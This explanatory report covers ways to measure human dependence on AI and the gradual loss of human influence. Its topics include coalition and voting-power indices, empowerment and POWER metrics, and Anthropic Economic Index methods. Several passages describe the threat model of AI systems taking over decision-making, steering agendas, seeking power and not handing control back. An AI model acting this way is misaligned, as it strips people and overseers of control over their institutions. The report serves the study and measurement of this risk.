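# Measuring human dependence on AI and the erosion of human influence

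## What people want to measure, and why

Researchers studying human dependence on artificial intelligence (AI) want to know how much work people and institutions hand over to AI, how well they could manage without it, and whether people keep their say over the economy, government and culture. Statistical agencies, economists, AI companies and safety researchers collect data relevant to these questions. Much of the interest comes from the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which is that humans may lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in the roles they now fill, without a takeover or any single event that would raise an alarm. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the hypothesis at length in *Gradual Disempowerment* and asked for ways to detect and measure the loss.

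### Why it matters that institutions need people

Governments, markets and cultures produce much of what people want, though very imperfectly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that two kinds of human influence keep them doing so. People have explicit influence when they deliberately steer institutions by voting, striking, boycotting a company or buying from one they approve of. They also have implicit influence, which the paper treats as possibly more important, simply because institutions need them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a company needs workers and customers. Even if nobody votes, these institutions have to keep people alive, reasonably skilled and reasonably willing to cooperate.

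In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP (the value of everything the economy produces), and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply it, and the customer's money comes mainly from their own work. If AI did that work, wages would shrink, and so would consumers' influence over what the economy produces.

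The reasoning for states is similar. Governments that needed an educated workforce and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police, and they can refuse orders. In culture, ideas have always needed human minds to spread, and a community that adopted a harmful enough idea tended to fail, so the idea died out too. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas would weaken that limit.

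The closest thing to a historical test is the rentier state, a government that lives on outside income such as oil revenue instead of its citizens' taxes. Citizens who pay little tax engage less in politics, and the government can use its income to buy the loyalty of the people it needs, chiefly the elites and the army. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same to happen gradually under a government that lives on taxes from AI profits. The comparison is suggestive, but it could overstate or understate the risk. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so outside income alone does not determine the outcome. But an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, and AI might replace those too.

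Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI could compete with people at nearly every cognitive task, which would leave them with less other work to do. This could happen without anyone intending it. A firm that keeps a person in charge of every decision may lose to a faster rival that doesn't, and states face the same pressure from other states. People would presumably notice and push back, and critics think the scenario gives too little weight to their resistance. Kulveit and colleagues reply that fixing the problem in one part of society can make it worse in another. Suppose a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Citizens are better off, but they now depend on the state for their living, and the state no longer needs their taxes.

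The paper supports all of this with argument and contains no measurement of influence that people have already lost. Its central step, that people will matter less once they are needed less, rests on the oil states and on a reading of how schooling and the vote spread. The claim is also hard to check with the usual statistics, which could look healthy for years. In the milder version, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous, GDP grows, crime falls and public services improve while their part in decisions shrinks. A simplified model in the paper even has wages rising for a while before they collapse.

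*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could end human civilisation or human control of it, uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. Dependence or a temporary handover does not qualify.

### The metrics in the original proposal

National accounts divide income between labour and capital. Kulveit and colleagues want to add AI's share of GDP as a separate category, since AI earnings would otherwise be counted as capital income, along with the returns on buildings and machinery. They would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth is divided between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people.

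For culture, they propose measuring how much widely consumed content comes mainly from humans and how much from AI, how common and deep relationships between people and AI systems are, and how cultural transmission changes as AI spreads. They also propose testing AI systems' ability to move people emotionally, write persuasive prose, and create new ideologies. Finally, they want closer monitoring of how AI systems already in use influence their users.

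The political metrics are the complexity of legislation (a proxy for whether a human can understand it), AI's role in legal processes, policy-making and the security forces, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms can change outcomes. The paper also proposes separate metrics for research and education. Because it expects losses in one area to spread to others, it also calls for early warnings of feedback loops, data on AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation (where economic power turns into political power), and studies of earlier technological transitions.

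This is more a list of things people would like to measure than a method for measuring them. Most of the items measure how much AI is present, but *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, objects that heavy use of AI need not disempower anyone. Complexity of legislation is also a doubtful proxy, since laws became hard to read long before AI. The item on democratic mechanisms comes closest to measuring influence itself, but the paper gives no procedure for calculating it. A deeper difficulty, which Kulveit and colleagues concede, is that many of these systems have no outside reference point for judging how well they serve people.

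They leave three research questions open:

- How can one distinguish AI that usefully augments human abilities from AI that displaces human influence?
- At what thresholds or tipping points does human influence become critically compromised?
- How can one measure whether an intervention works?

These questions remain open. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) restates all three as priorities and warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they have ceded authority. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) report that no widely accepted metrics exist and offer a mathematical model to supply some. Others have started from the data they have. *Tracking AI Influence* is a public dashboard for such indicators, and the AI company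 Anthropic describes its study of users' conversations as a first step toward measuring a worry that had been mostly theoretical.

### Adoption, delegation, dependence and influence

People often confuse four different things. Adoption is how many people or organisations use AI, and how often. Delegation is giving AI a task or decision that a person would otherwise have handled. Dependence is how much worse a person or institution would do after losing access to AI. Human influence is how much outcomes would change if people wanted something different.

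The example below follows a town planning office that starts drafting its decisions with AI. Ten officers handle 100 building applications a month, ten each. An officer writes a report on each application, and a committee of elected councillors decides. The numbers are invented, and each step changes only one quantity.

| Stage | Officers using AI (adoption) | Reports AI drafts (delegation) | Decisions the office would miss in a month without AI (dependence) | Decisions that would change if the council changed its policy (influence) |
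|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 of 10 | 30 | 5 | 20 |
| Six more officers ask AI for comments | 10 of 10 | 30 | 5 | 20 |
| Those six let AI write the first draft | 10 of 10 | 90 | 5 | 20 |
| New staff never learn to draft unaided | 10 of 10 | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| Recommendations stop following council policy | 10 of 10 | 90 | 60 | 2 |

In an office of ten officers, four use an AI tool at first, and it drafts 30 of their 40 reports. The other six then start asking it to comment on reports they have written. Nobody gave such comments before, so adoption more than doubles but AI takes over no more of the officers' work. Later, the six have it write the first drafts they used to write themselves. They use the tool as often as before, and because they check each draft against the file so thoroughly that they save no time, losing the AI would disrupt the office no more than it would have earlier.

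Then several experienced officers retire, and their successors have only ever corrected the tool's drafts. The same number of people use the tool for the same reports, but a month without it would now leave 60 applications undecided. Human influence has not changed yet, because the officers still tell the tool what the council wants and correct it when it gets this wrong.

In the last step, the council votes for more flats near the station. The tool keeps making recommendations based on past decisions, the officers no longer correct it on this point, and the committee approves what it receives. A change of policy that would once have altered 20 decisions now alters two, although the committee still has its legal powers. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same pattern at national scale, where politicians still formally decide but look to AI for advice on what laws to pass, how to write them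 and what the law already is.

Real offices would rarely change in such a neat order, and the quantities surely affect one another. Influence can also rise with AI use, for example if AI helps residents understand a planning file they could never follow before, and they object in time. A count of users would look the same whether influence rose or fell.

### Indicators, and when they move

Nobody can observe influence directly, so researchers rely on indicators, which are numbers that stand in for it. Indicators of adoption are the easiest to find. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put AI users at 17.8% of the world's working-age population in the first quarter of 2026, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported Microsoft's second-quarter figure as 18.8% in *微软报告* ("Microsoft report"). Census Bureau figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every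 two weeks* show that the share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026. Faisal (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots* that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users by December.

Even these simple counts can misrepresent what they are meant to measure. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that the ChatGPT total can include one person more than once if they have several accounts or devices. The Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", but in November 2025 it began to ask about "any" business function. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, notes that measured adoption jumped from about 10% to about 18%, with no comparable jump in what businesses were doing. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau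 and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that since October 19, 2026, following an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI.

Adoption figures are also a poor measure of how much people delegate to AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the same Census survey, found that 57% of the US firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

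A measure's timing matters as much as its accuracy. A leading indicator moves before the change of interest, and a lagging indicator moves after it. In the planning office, the share of new officers who have ever written a report unaided would fall well before anyone noticed the dependence, while the backlog after a system failure would reveal it too late. The Census Bureau already collects a leading indicator of AI adoption by asking firms about their plans. The Federal Reserve (2026) observed that around 9% of US firms expected at the beginning of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that adoption had reached about that level by the end of June. Nobody has yet shown that any measure gives similar advance notice of a change in human influence.

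Employment will probably be slow to show AI's effects. When the Census Bureau asked businesses in the winter of 2023–24 how AI had affected their total employment over six months, 94.6% of answers were "no change". Two years later, with far more firms using AI, the figure was 95.7%. Tabarrok reads this as good news so far, and it may be, but businesses would give the same answers if the effect had not arrived yet. Expectations might give earlier notice, but they conflict. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees predicted a rise of 0.5%.

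## Turning human influence into a quantity

To quantify human influence, a researcher has to compare the decisions an institution makes with the unobservable decisions it would have made if people had wanted something else. Voting theorists have worked on a version of this problem since the 1940s by counting how often one voter could change a result. Since 2005, researchers who study artificial agents have worked on another version by measuring how much an agent's actions can change what happens next. Proposals for tracking human influence as AI spreads draw on both.

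### Decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux build their model on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective choices. They describe decision-making in terms of decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, that option wins regardless of what everyone else prefers. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. The concept goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow, and *Arrow's Decisive Coalitions* points out that theorists have since had to distinguish several grades of decisiveness. For example, a coalition may be able to settle the choice between one pair of options but not another.

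The model's metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and how many of their members are human. Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI reduces human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power as members of the deciding groups. In AI agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

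Suppose a town's planning committee has five councillors and decides by majority. Any three can settle a question, and there are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. The table shows what happens if the town gives some of the seats to AI systems.

| Humans on the committee | Minimal coalitions | All human | All AI | Average human share |
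|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 80% |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 20% |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

With two AI members, one of the ten coalitions has three humans, six have two humans and one AI, and three have one human and two AIs. The average human share is therefore 60%, the same as the human share of the seats. The two figures match in every row because all members have equal votes, so the average adds no information beyond the membership list. The number of all-human coalitions is more informative, falling from ten to four with the first replacement and reaching zero with the third. As long as three humans remain, they can decide anything they agree on. When only two remain, they can no longer do so, and the three AI members can decide without them. Moon and Boudreaux want their metrics to detect this kind of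 uneven change.

Disenfranchisement affects the numbers differently. If the town abolishes two seats and leaves three councillors, any two of them form a minimal coalition. There are only three such coalitions, all still human, and a decision needs two people to agree instead of three.

The model ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. Social choice theorists call such a group an oligarchy, or a dictator if it has only one member. Arrow proved that some reasonable demands on a voting rule produce a dictator. When there are at least three options, one voter always gets their way if the rule must produce a consistent ranking from any combination of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, and compare two options only by how voters rank those two. Majority voting avoids this because its rankings can be inconsistent, with one majority preferring A to B, another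 B to C and another C to A.

The end state therefore has a precise meaning, but a human committee that must be unanimous also meets the condition. The five councillors can settle anything only by acting together, so the committee has one minimal coalition even though nobody has lost influence to AI. Anyone monitoring for the end state would also have to check who belongs to the coalition.

The mathematics of coalitions also doesn't show that the loss of human influence would be permanent. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives separate reasons to expect permanence. AI systems in control would have to decide to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decision-making structures would be difficult. These claims about how institutions behave are plausible, but they need their own evidence.

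### Who chooses the options

Boudreaux considers agenda control the most subtle of the pathways, because people wouldn't know about the options an AI had left out. Suppose an AI picks two of ten possible schemes for a vacant site, and the councillors on the all-human committee vote between them. The committee still has ten minimal coalitions of three humans each, so a measure based on votes gives the same result as before.

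Their influence is smaller, though. Suppose that majorities on the committee would rank the ten schemes consistently from best to worst. If the AI picks two at random, the committee's favourite is one of them only a fifth of the time, and the winner's average rank is between third and fourth. If somebody has set up the AI to favour a particular scheme, it can get that scheme through by pairing it with one the committee likes less, unless the scheme is the committee's last choice.

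Long before AI, clerks and committee chairs could steer votes by setting the agenda. In the 1970s Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved that when options differ in several respects at once, majority voting usually has no stable winner, and a suitable sequence of votes can lead to any policy. Councillors can at least question or replace a human agenda-setter.

An analyst can count the AI as a participant by treating the shortlist as part of the decision. A scheme then passes only if the AI lists it and at least three councillors vote for it. There are still ten minimal coalitions, but each now has four members, including the AI. The metrics therefore reveal agenda control only if the analyst counts setting the agenda as part of the decision.

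### Voting power

Counting coalitions gives no figure for how much power each member has. Voting-power indices supply one, and the best known is the Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose invented in 1946 and which takes its name from John Banzhaf. To calculate it for one member, list every way the other members could vote yes or no, and count the cases in which this member's vote would decide the result. These cases are the member's swings. With n members, the others can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, so a member with sᵢ swings has the index

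βᵢ = sᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹

A member's Banzhaf index is their chance of deciding the result if everyone else votes yes or no independently and with equal probability. On a committee of five that decides by majority vote, the other four can vote in 16 ways. In six of them exactly two vote yes, which leaves the fifth member to decide, so each member's index is 6/16, or 0.375. A member's power can differ a lot from their share of the votes. If three shareholders hold 50, 49 and 1 votes and a motion needs 51, the second and third have the same index, because each can pass a motion with the first shareholder's support but not without it.

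If three humans and two AIs sit on a committee and all vote independently, the AIs hold 40% of the voting power. But two copies of the same model might well vote the same way every time. They would then act as one member with two votes, whose index is 0.75, compared with 0.25 for each human. That would give the AIs half the voting power.

The index can also measure agenda control. If a scheme needs both a place on the AI's shortlist and three votes, the AI's index is 0.5, or 35% of the total, and each councillor's falls from 0.375 to 0.1875. The Shapley–Shubik index, which considers every order in which members could join a coalition and counts how often each one makes it a winning one, puts the AI's share at 50%. The two indices make different assumptions about how coalitions form, and neither is the correct one in general, so a claim that AI holds a third of the power in an institution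 means little without the name of the index.

Both indices need only a list of members, the number of votes each holds and the rule for passing a motion. They therefore don't account for councillors following parties or deferring to advice. If all five councillors approved whatever an AI recommended, each would still have a Banzhaf index of 0.375. Correcting for this would require records of how councillors voted and what the AI recommended, including enough cases in which the two could have differed.

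A second problem arises when the group is large. In an electorate of a million, under the same assumptions, one voter has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of deciding a yes-or-no vote. If an AI took over the decision, each person's index would fall only from 0.0008 to zero, even though the voters together would have lost all their influence over the decision. Collective influence therefore has to be measured for the group as a whole.

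### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent could affect what it later perceives. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it gives them an option they may want later. The formula comes from information theory:

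E(r) = maximum over p(a) of I(S; A | r)

Here r is the current state of the world, A is the agent's action, S is what the agent perceives afterwards, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. The maximum is over every possible choice of p(a), so empowerment measures what the agent could do rather than what it does. When each action has one certain result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results the agent can reach, so an agent that can reach eight results has 3 bits of empowerment and an agent whose actions all lead to the same result has 0.

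A committee that can choose freely among ten schemes has 3.3 bits of empowerment. If an AI has already cut the list to two, the committee has 1 bit, and if the AI submits a single scheme that will go ahead regardless, it has zero. So empowerment falls even though the count of votes stayed the same. But the result depends on what counts as an action. If the councillors can tell the AI in advance what they are looking for, and the shortlist follows their instructions, then giving instructions is also an action and the committee can again choose any of the ten schemes.

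Calculating empowerment requires the probability of each result after each possible action. Records of which results usually follow which actions are not enough, because Salge and colleagues require ruling out common causes and reverse influence. For example, a committee may approve most of the schemes that get built only because councillors and developers like the same designs. Experiments could separate cause from coincidence, but no town will approve buildings at random for research. An accurate simulation would avoid that problem. The calculation also gets harder as plans get longer. An agent in a maze with five possible actions at each step has 3,125 possible five-step sequences.

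Empowerment also treats every distinguishable result as equally important. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One AI assistant lets the person flip seven switches freely but blocks all four goals. Another freezes the switches but lets the person reach any of the goals. Empowerment is 9 bits with the first assistant and only 3.7 bits with the second. A benefits website that let claimants change every colour and font, but gave them no way to appeal a refusal, could score well on this measure for the same reason.

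### POWER

Goals can come into the definition directly. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and write their measure of it in capitals, as POWER. They developed it to study whether AI agents would tend to seek power, but the definition applies to any agent:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]

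R is a reward function, which represents a goal by giving every state of the world a score. V(s) is the highest total score the agent could expect to collect starting from state s, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(s) removes the score of the starting state, which the agent can't control, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. The calculation then averages over many reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution.

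Suppose each of the committee's ten schemes has a random score between 0 and 1, and whatever the town builds is permanent. The best of k such scores averages k/(k + 1), so a free choice among all ten schemes has a POWER of 10/11, or 0.91. POWER falls to 2/3 if the AI narrows the choice to two schemes without regard to their scores, and to 1/2 if it leaves the committee only one. Turner and colleagues get the same values, 1/2 for a state with no way out and 2/3 for a state with two lasting options.

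Calculating POWER requires the same model of cause and effect as empowerment, plus a list of goals and their weights. The choice of goals and weights strongly affects the result. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal considered is to end up in an inescapable state, that state has the highest possible POWER. Similarly, if the list contained only what people want today, an AI that locked those wishes in place forever would score perfectly, even though nobody could change their mind afterwards. But if the list contained every conceivable arrangement of the world, the average would mostly reflect things that nobody will ever want. Opinion surveys can help identify present wishes, but someone would still have to judge which other wishes people might come to have.

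### A remote control with unlabelled buttons

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* considers using formal notions like these and raises an objection. If an AI gives a person a remote control for the universe but doesn't explain the buttons, the person isn't very empowered, because they could bring about almost anything but have no idea how.

Suppose the remote has eight buttons, each with a different permanent effect, and the holder may press only one. The holder is the sole member of the only minimal coalition. The holder can produce eight different results, so empowerment is 3 bits, and POWER is calculated as if the holder presses the best button for every goal. All three results are the same whether or not the buttons have labels, so the objection holds for the basic definitions.

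Both measures can be adjusted to account for what the agent doesn't know. Salge and colleagues also define empowerment for an agent that doesn't know which state the world is in, by averaging over the possible states before calculating the maximum. If any button could have any effect, pressing a particular one makes no predictable difference. Turner and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with POWER. Someone could in principle choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that they have the power to win. Their alternative version of POWER replaces the best possible choices with the best ones the agent knows how to make.

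Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from people's limits. For each goal a person might have, they estimate C, the chance that the person would achieve it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The estimate uses a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes. Individual power is then

I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

Squaring favours reliable success, so two certain goals count for more than four that each have a 50% chance of success. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), describes its version as roughly the number of goals a person can choose to reach, given their information, their cognitive abilities and how others behave. The table below applies all these measures to the remote control, with the eight effects as the possible goals and no discount for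 delay.

| Measure | Labelled buttons | Unlabelled buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf index | 1 | 1 |
| Empowerment, if the effects are taken as known | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Empowerment, averaged over possible effects | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| POWER, with the best possible choices | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| POWER, with choices the holder knows how to make | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Sum of squared chances (C₁² + C₂² + …) | 8 | 0.125 |

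The repaired measures give sensible answers, but they need data on what people understand as well as what they are allowed to do. The online post suggests collecting it by testing how well people can predict a system's behaviour. For example, a planning officer could read an application and guess the AI's recommendation before seeing it. The post contrasts an artist who can carry out a particular vision with someone who prompts an AI for pictures and chooses among the results, which it likens to curation. Being able to undo mistakes also matters, because the holder of reversible buttons could learn by pressing them.

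Heitzig and Potham also combine many people's power into one number, using a formula that gives the least powerful people the most weight. In a simple version, two people with 3 bits of power each have a combined score of 2. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the average is still 3 but the combined score drops to 0.9. Choosing this formula is partly a moral decision about inequality, but so is choosing an average, which would hide a change in which a few people with powerful AI gained the influence that everyone else lost.

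Labels can also be wrong. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine a device that delivers whichever of two goals a person pursues 90% of the time, and otherwise fails in the same way for both. Then someone swaps the wires, so that pursuing either goal produces the other. An observer can still learn 0.9 bits about the person's goal from the result, the same as before the swap, but the person now never gets what they want. The example exposes a gap in the definition of influence, which is satisfied even when outcomes change with people's wishes in the wrong direction, as in a town that gets fewer flats whenever its council votes for more.

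### Applying the measures to real institutions

Researchers can't identify the decisive coalitions from an organisation chart. On paper, three of the five councillors can approve a building. In practice, they may approve whatever a planning officer recommends, and the officer may send on whatever the AI drafted. In that case, the decisive coalition is the officer and the AI, or perhaps the AI alone. It may also include the vendor that writes the AI's instructions.

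A group shows that it is decisive only when it prevails over others who want something different. If councillors and the AI agree on 98 applications out of 100, all the direct evidence about who decides comes from the other two, which may be unusual cases. There are also too many groups to test, since twenty people can form more than a million coalitions. A researcher would have to use the formal rules and interviews to narrow them down, and could easily miss an informal group that nobody mentions.

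Boudreaux suggests tracking simpler trends, such as how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI handles one task or many. Each of these indicators can change for reasons unrelated to influence. For instance, people override an AI less often when its advice improves. In June 2026, RAND was working on "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making.

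For services that keep detailed records, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer something closer to a direct calculation. It needs a list of N possible goals and two statistics from the records. P is the share of interactions in which people get what they were after, and K is the average number of goals on the list that an interaction fulfils, whether or not anyone wanted them. K/N, or q for short, is then the success rate to expect by chance. The formula is

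d = P log₂(P / q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P) / (1 − q))

If all the goals are equally common, d is a lower limit on how many bits an observer could learn about people's goals from what happened to them. For example, suppose equal numbers of people come to an AI customer service desk for a refund, a replacement, a repair or a cancellation, and everyone leaves with exactly one of these. If 90% get what they came for (P = 0.9), d is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. If the desk gives everyone a refund, d is zero, although a simple satisfaction rate would be 25% because a quarter of the customers happened to want one. However, d rises to 0.42 bits if nobody ever gets what they want, so the analyst also has to check that P is higher than chance.

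The hard part is knowing what each person wanted. A service desk can ask its customers, but parliaments rarely record this. The result also depends on the list of goals. If the company draws up the list, the figures may leave out customers who wanted to speak to a human.

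## Counting delegated work from AI companies' usage records

A planning office can count the reports its AI tool drafts, but no statistical agency adds up such counts for a whole economy. The companies that run AI models come closest, because every request passes through their systems. Axios noted in *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) that only these companies can see directly what people do with their tools. Outsiders therefore depend on what the companies choose to publish.

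Anthropic has published the Anthropic Economic Index since February 2025. It tracks which tasks people bring to Claude, the company's AI model, and how they divide the work with it. Many people use Claude through Claude.ai, a chat website and app. Businesses can also connect their own software to Claude through an application programming interface (API), so that a shop's website, for instance, can send customers' questions to Claude automatically.

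### How a conversation becomes a statistic

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. For example, when a planning officer pastes a building application into Claude.ai and asks for a draft report, the conversation can enter the index if it is in the sample. For the main analyses in the first edition, the sample was a million conversations from December 16–23, 2024. It included free users and individual subscribers but no business accounts.

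Claude reads the sampled conversations within a system called Clio, so that Anthropic's staff don't have to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced the system in *Clio* (2024). It extracts chosen features of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, with instructions to leave out personal details. It can also group similar conversations, discard groups that are too small, and have a model grade each group's summary for privacy from 1 to 5. This description comes from *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how someone might extract private information from Clio's output.

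A model then checks whether the conversation could possibly involve an occupational task. This criterion is loose, and 23% of the conversations that met it were not work, though most of those still resembled something people do for a living.

Next, Claude matches the conversation to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which describes nearly 20,000 tasks. The full list was too long for the model to process at once, so the researchers used Claude to arrange it as a tree, with 12 broad groups at the top, then 474 narrower ones, then the individual tasks. Claude picks the best branch at each level. It might match the officer's request to a task listed under urban planners. If several occupations share a task, each gets an equal part of the count.

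Finally, Claude labels how the user and the AI worked together. Anthropic leaves out any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts, which protects privacy and removes some noise.

People reviewed 150 conversations to check the matching. They found the broad group acceptable in 95.3% of cases and the individual task in 86%. The reviewers could read only conversations that users had submitted as feedback, which may differ from ordinary ones.

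Even a correct match doesn't show who the user is. A homeowner who asks Claude about a neighbour's extension can add to the count for urban planners, just as Handa and colleagues found that people planning their own meals added to the count for dietitians. The homeowner might never have hired a planner, in which case no planner has lost work. The index therefore counts both delegated work and activity that wouldn't have happened without AI.

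The same problem affects its figures on how widely AI has spread. In the first edition, about 36% of occupations showed Claude use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and about 4% in at least three-quarters. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic combined all its samples and put the first figure at about 49%. This cumulative figure can't fall, and in the first edition a task counted if it appeared in just 15 conversations out of a million. The figure shows where somebody has tried Claude, but not how much of an occupation's work has moved to it. Anthropic's separate measure of observed exposure gives more weight to automated and work-related use.

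### Automation and augmentation

Claude chooses among five labels, which Anthropic groups into automation and augmentation. The examples here again come from an imaginary planning office.

| Label | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | An officer asks for a complete report and takes the first version |
| Feedback loop | Automation | An officer has Claude repair a spreadsheet, pasting in each new error message |
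| Task iteration | Augmentation | An officer and Claude work through several drafts |
| Learning | Augmentation | An officer asks Claude to explain a rule on building heights |
| Validation | Augmentation | An officer writes the report and asks Claude to check it |

If officers who used to ask for comments started asking for first drafts, the label on their requests would change from "validation" to "directive". The labels can therefore show a rise in delegation that a count of users would miss. But they can't show whether an officer depends on AI, because an experienced officer and a recruit who has never written a report unaided could type the same request and get the same label.

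The labels also describe only what happens in the chat window. An officer who takes Claude's first draft and spends an hour correcting it elsewhere counts as automating. For this reason, Handa and colleagues suggest that the true share of augmentation may be higher than they measured. But it could also be lower, because someone who asks for three changes of wording and then approves a report they haven't understood counts as collaborating.

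People who checked 150 of these labels agreed with 90.7% of them. The errors in the other 9.3% hardly affect the overall split if they are equally common in both directions, but could shift it by several percentage points if most of them mislabel augmentation as automation, or the reverse. Anthropic has also changed the model that does the labelling, so the errors may not cancel out when comparing one year with the next.

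### The measures added in January 2026

Translating a paragraph into French is highly automated, because the user hands over the whole job, but it leaves Claude little to decide. Anthropic (2026) gave this example when it added five measures to the index in January 2026, calling them economic primitives:

- task complexity, including how long the task would take a person with and without AI
- human and AI skills, including the education needed to understand the prompt and the response, and whether the user could have done the task alone
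- use case, meaning work, coursework or personal use
- AI autonomy, meaning how far the user leaves decisions to Claude, on a scale of 1 to 5
- task success, as judged by Claude

In the data for November 2025, about three-quarters of API use was automated, compared with less than half of chat use, yet chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average. A company that has Claude copy the totals from 10,000 invoices automates a lot of work but hands over few decisions. Someone who discusses a business plan with Claude for an hour may hand over more decisions. The autonomy score is therefore probably more useful than the share of automated use for tracking human influence.

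The autonomy score is also rough. Anthropic compared the new chat labels with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations, and tested the API labels on internal and artificial data. It aimed only for what it calls directional accuracy, meaning that a higher score should indicate more autonomy. Nobody has shown that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of the March edition, reports that the average autonomy score in chat rose from 3.38 in November to 3.41 in February. The difference is statistically significant at the 0.001 level, but almost any difference would be with a million conversations in each sample. A slight change in who uses Claude could also produce a difference this small.

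### What the series shows

The table gives the split for four samples of Claude.ai conversations. The remaining conversations fit none of the labels.

| Sample | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| December 16–23, 2024 | 41% | 56% |
| August 4–11, 2025 | 49% | 47% |
| November 13–20, 2025 | 45% | 52% |
| February 5–12, 2026 | 44% | 53% |

Handa and colleagues originally reported 43% and 57% for the first sample. The later figures are lower, apparently because their total includes the unlabelled conversations.

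In August 2025, automation exceeded collaboration for the first time. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, attributed the rise to directive conversations, which had grown from 27% to 39% of the total in eight months. They suggested that models had improved, or that users had learned to trust them with whole tasks. Three months later, the directive share had fallen to 32%. Anthropic then suggested that new features, such as memory and file creation, might have encouraged collaboration. These explanations are plausible, but Anthropic proposed them only after the share had changed.

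Changes in the labelling model could account for part of the movement. Appel and colleagues labelled the August sample with a newer version of Claude than Anthropic had used before. When they labelled the same conversations with the older version, automation came to 45% instead of 49%. Automation fell by the same four points between August and November, when Anthropic changed the model again. The increase since the first sample looks more solid, because directive use still rose significantly, and across a wide range of occupations, with the older labeller. In January Anthropic judged that the underlying trend was still towards automation. The February figure is consistent with that, but four samples between 41% and 49% are weak evidence of any trend.

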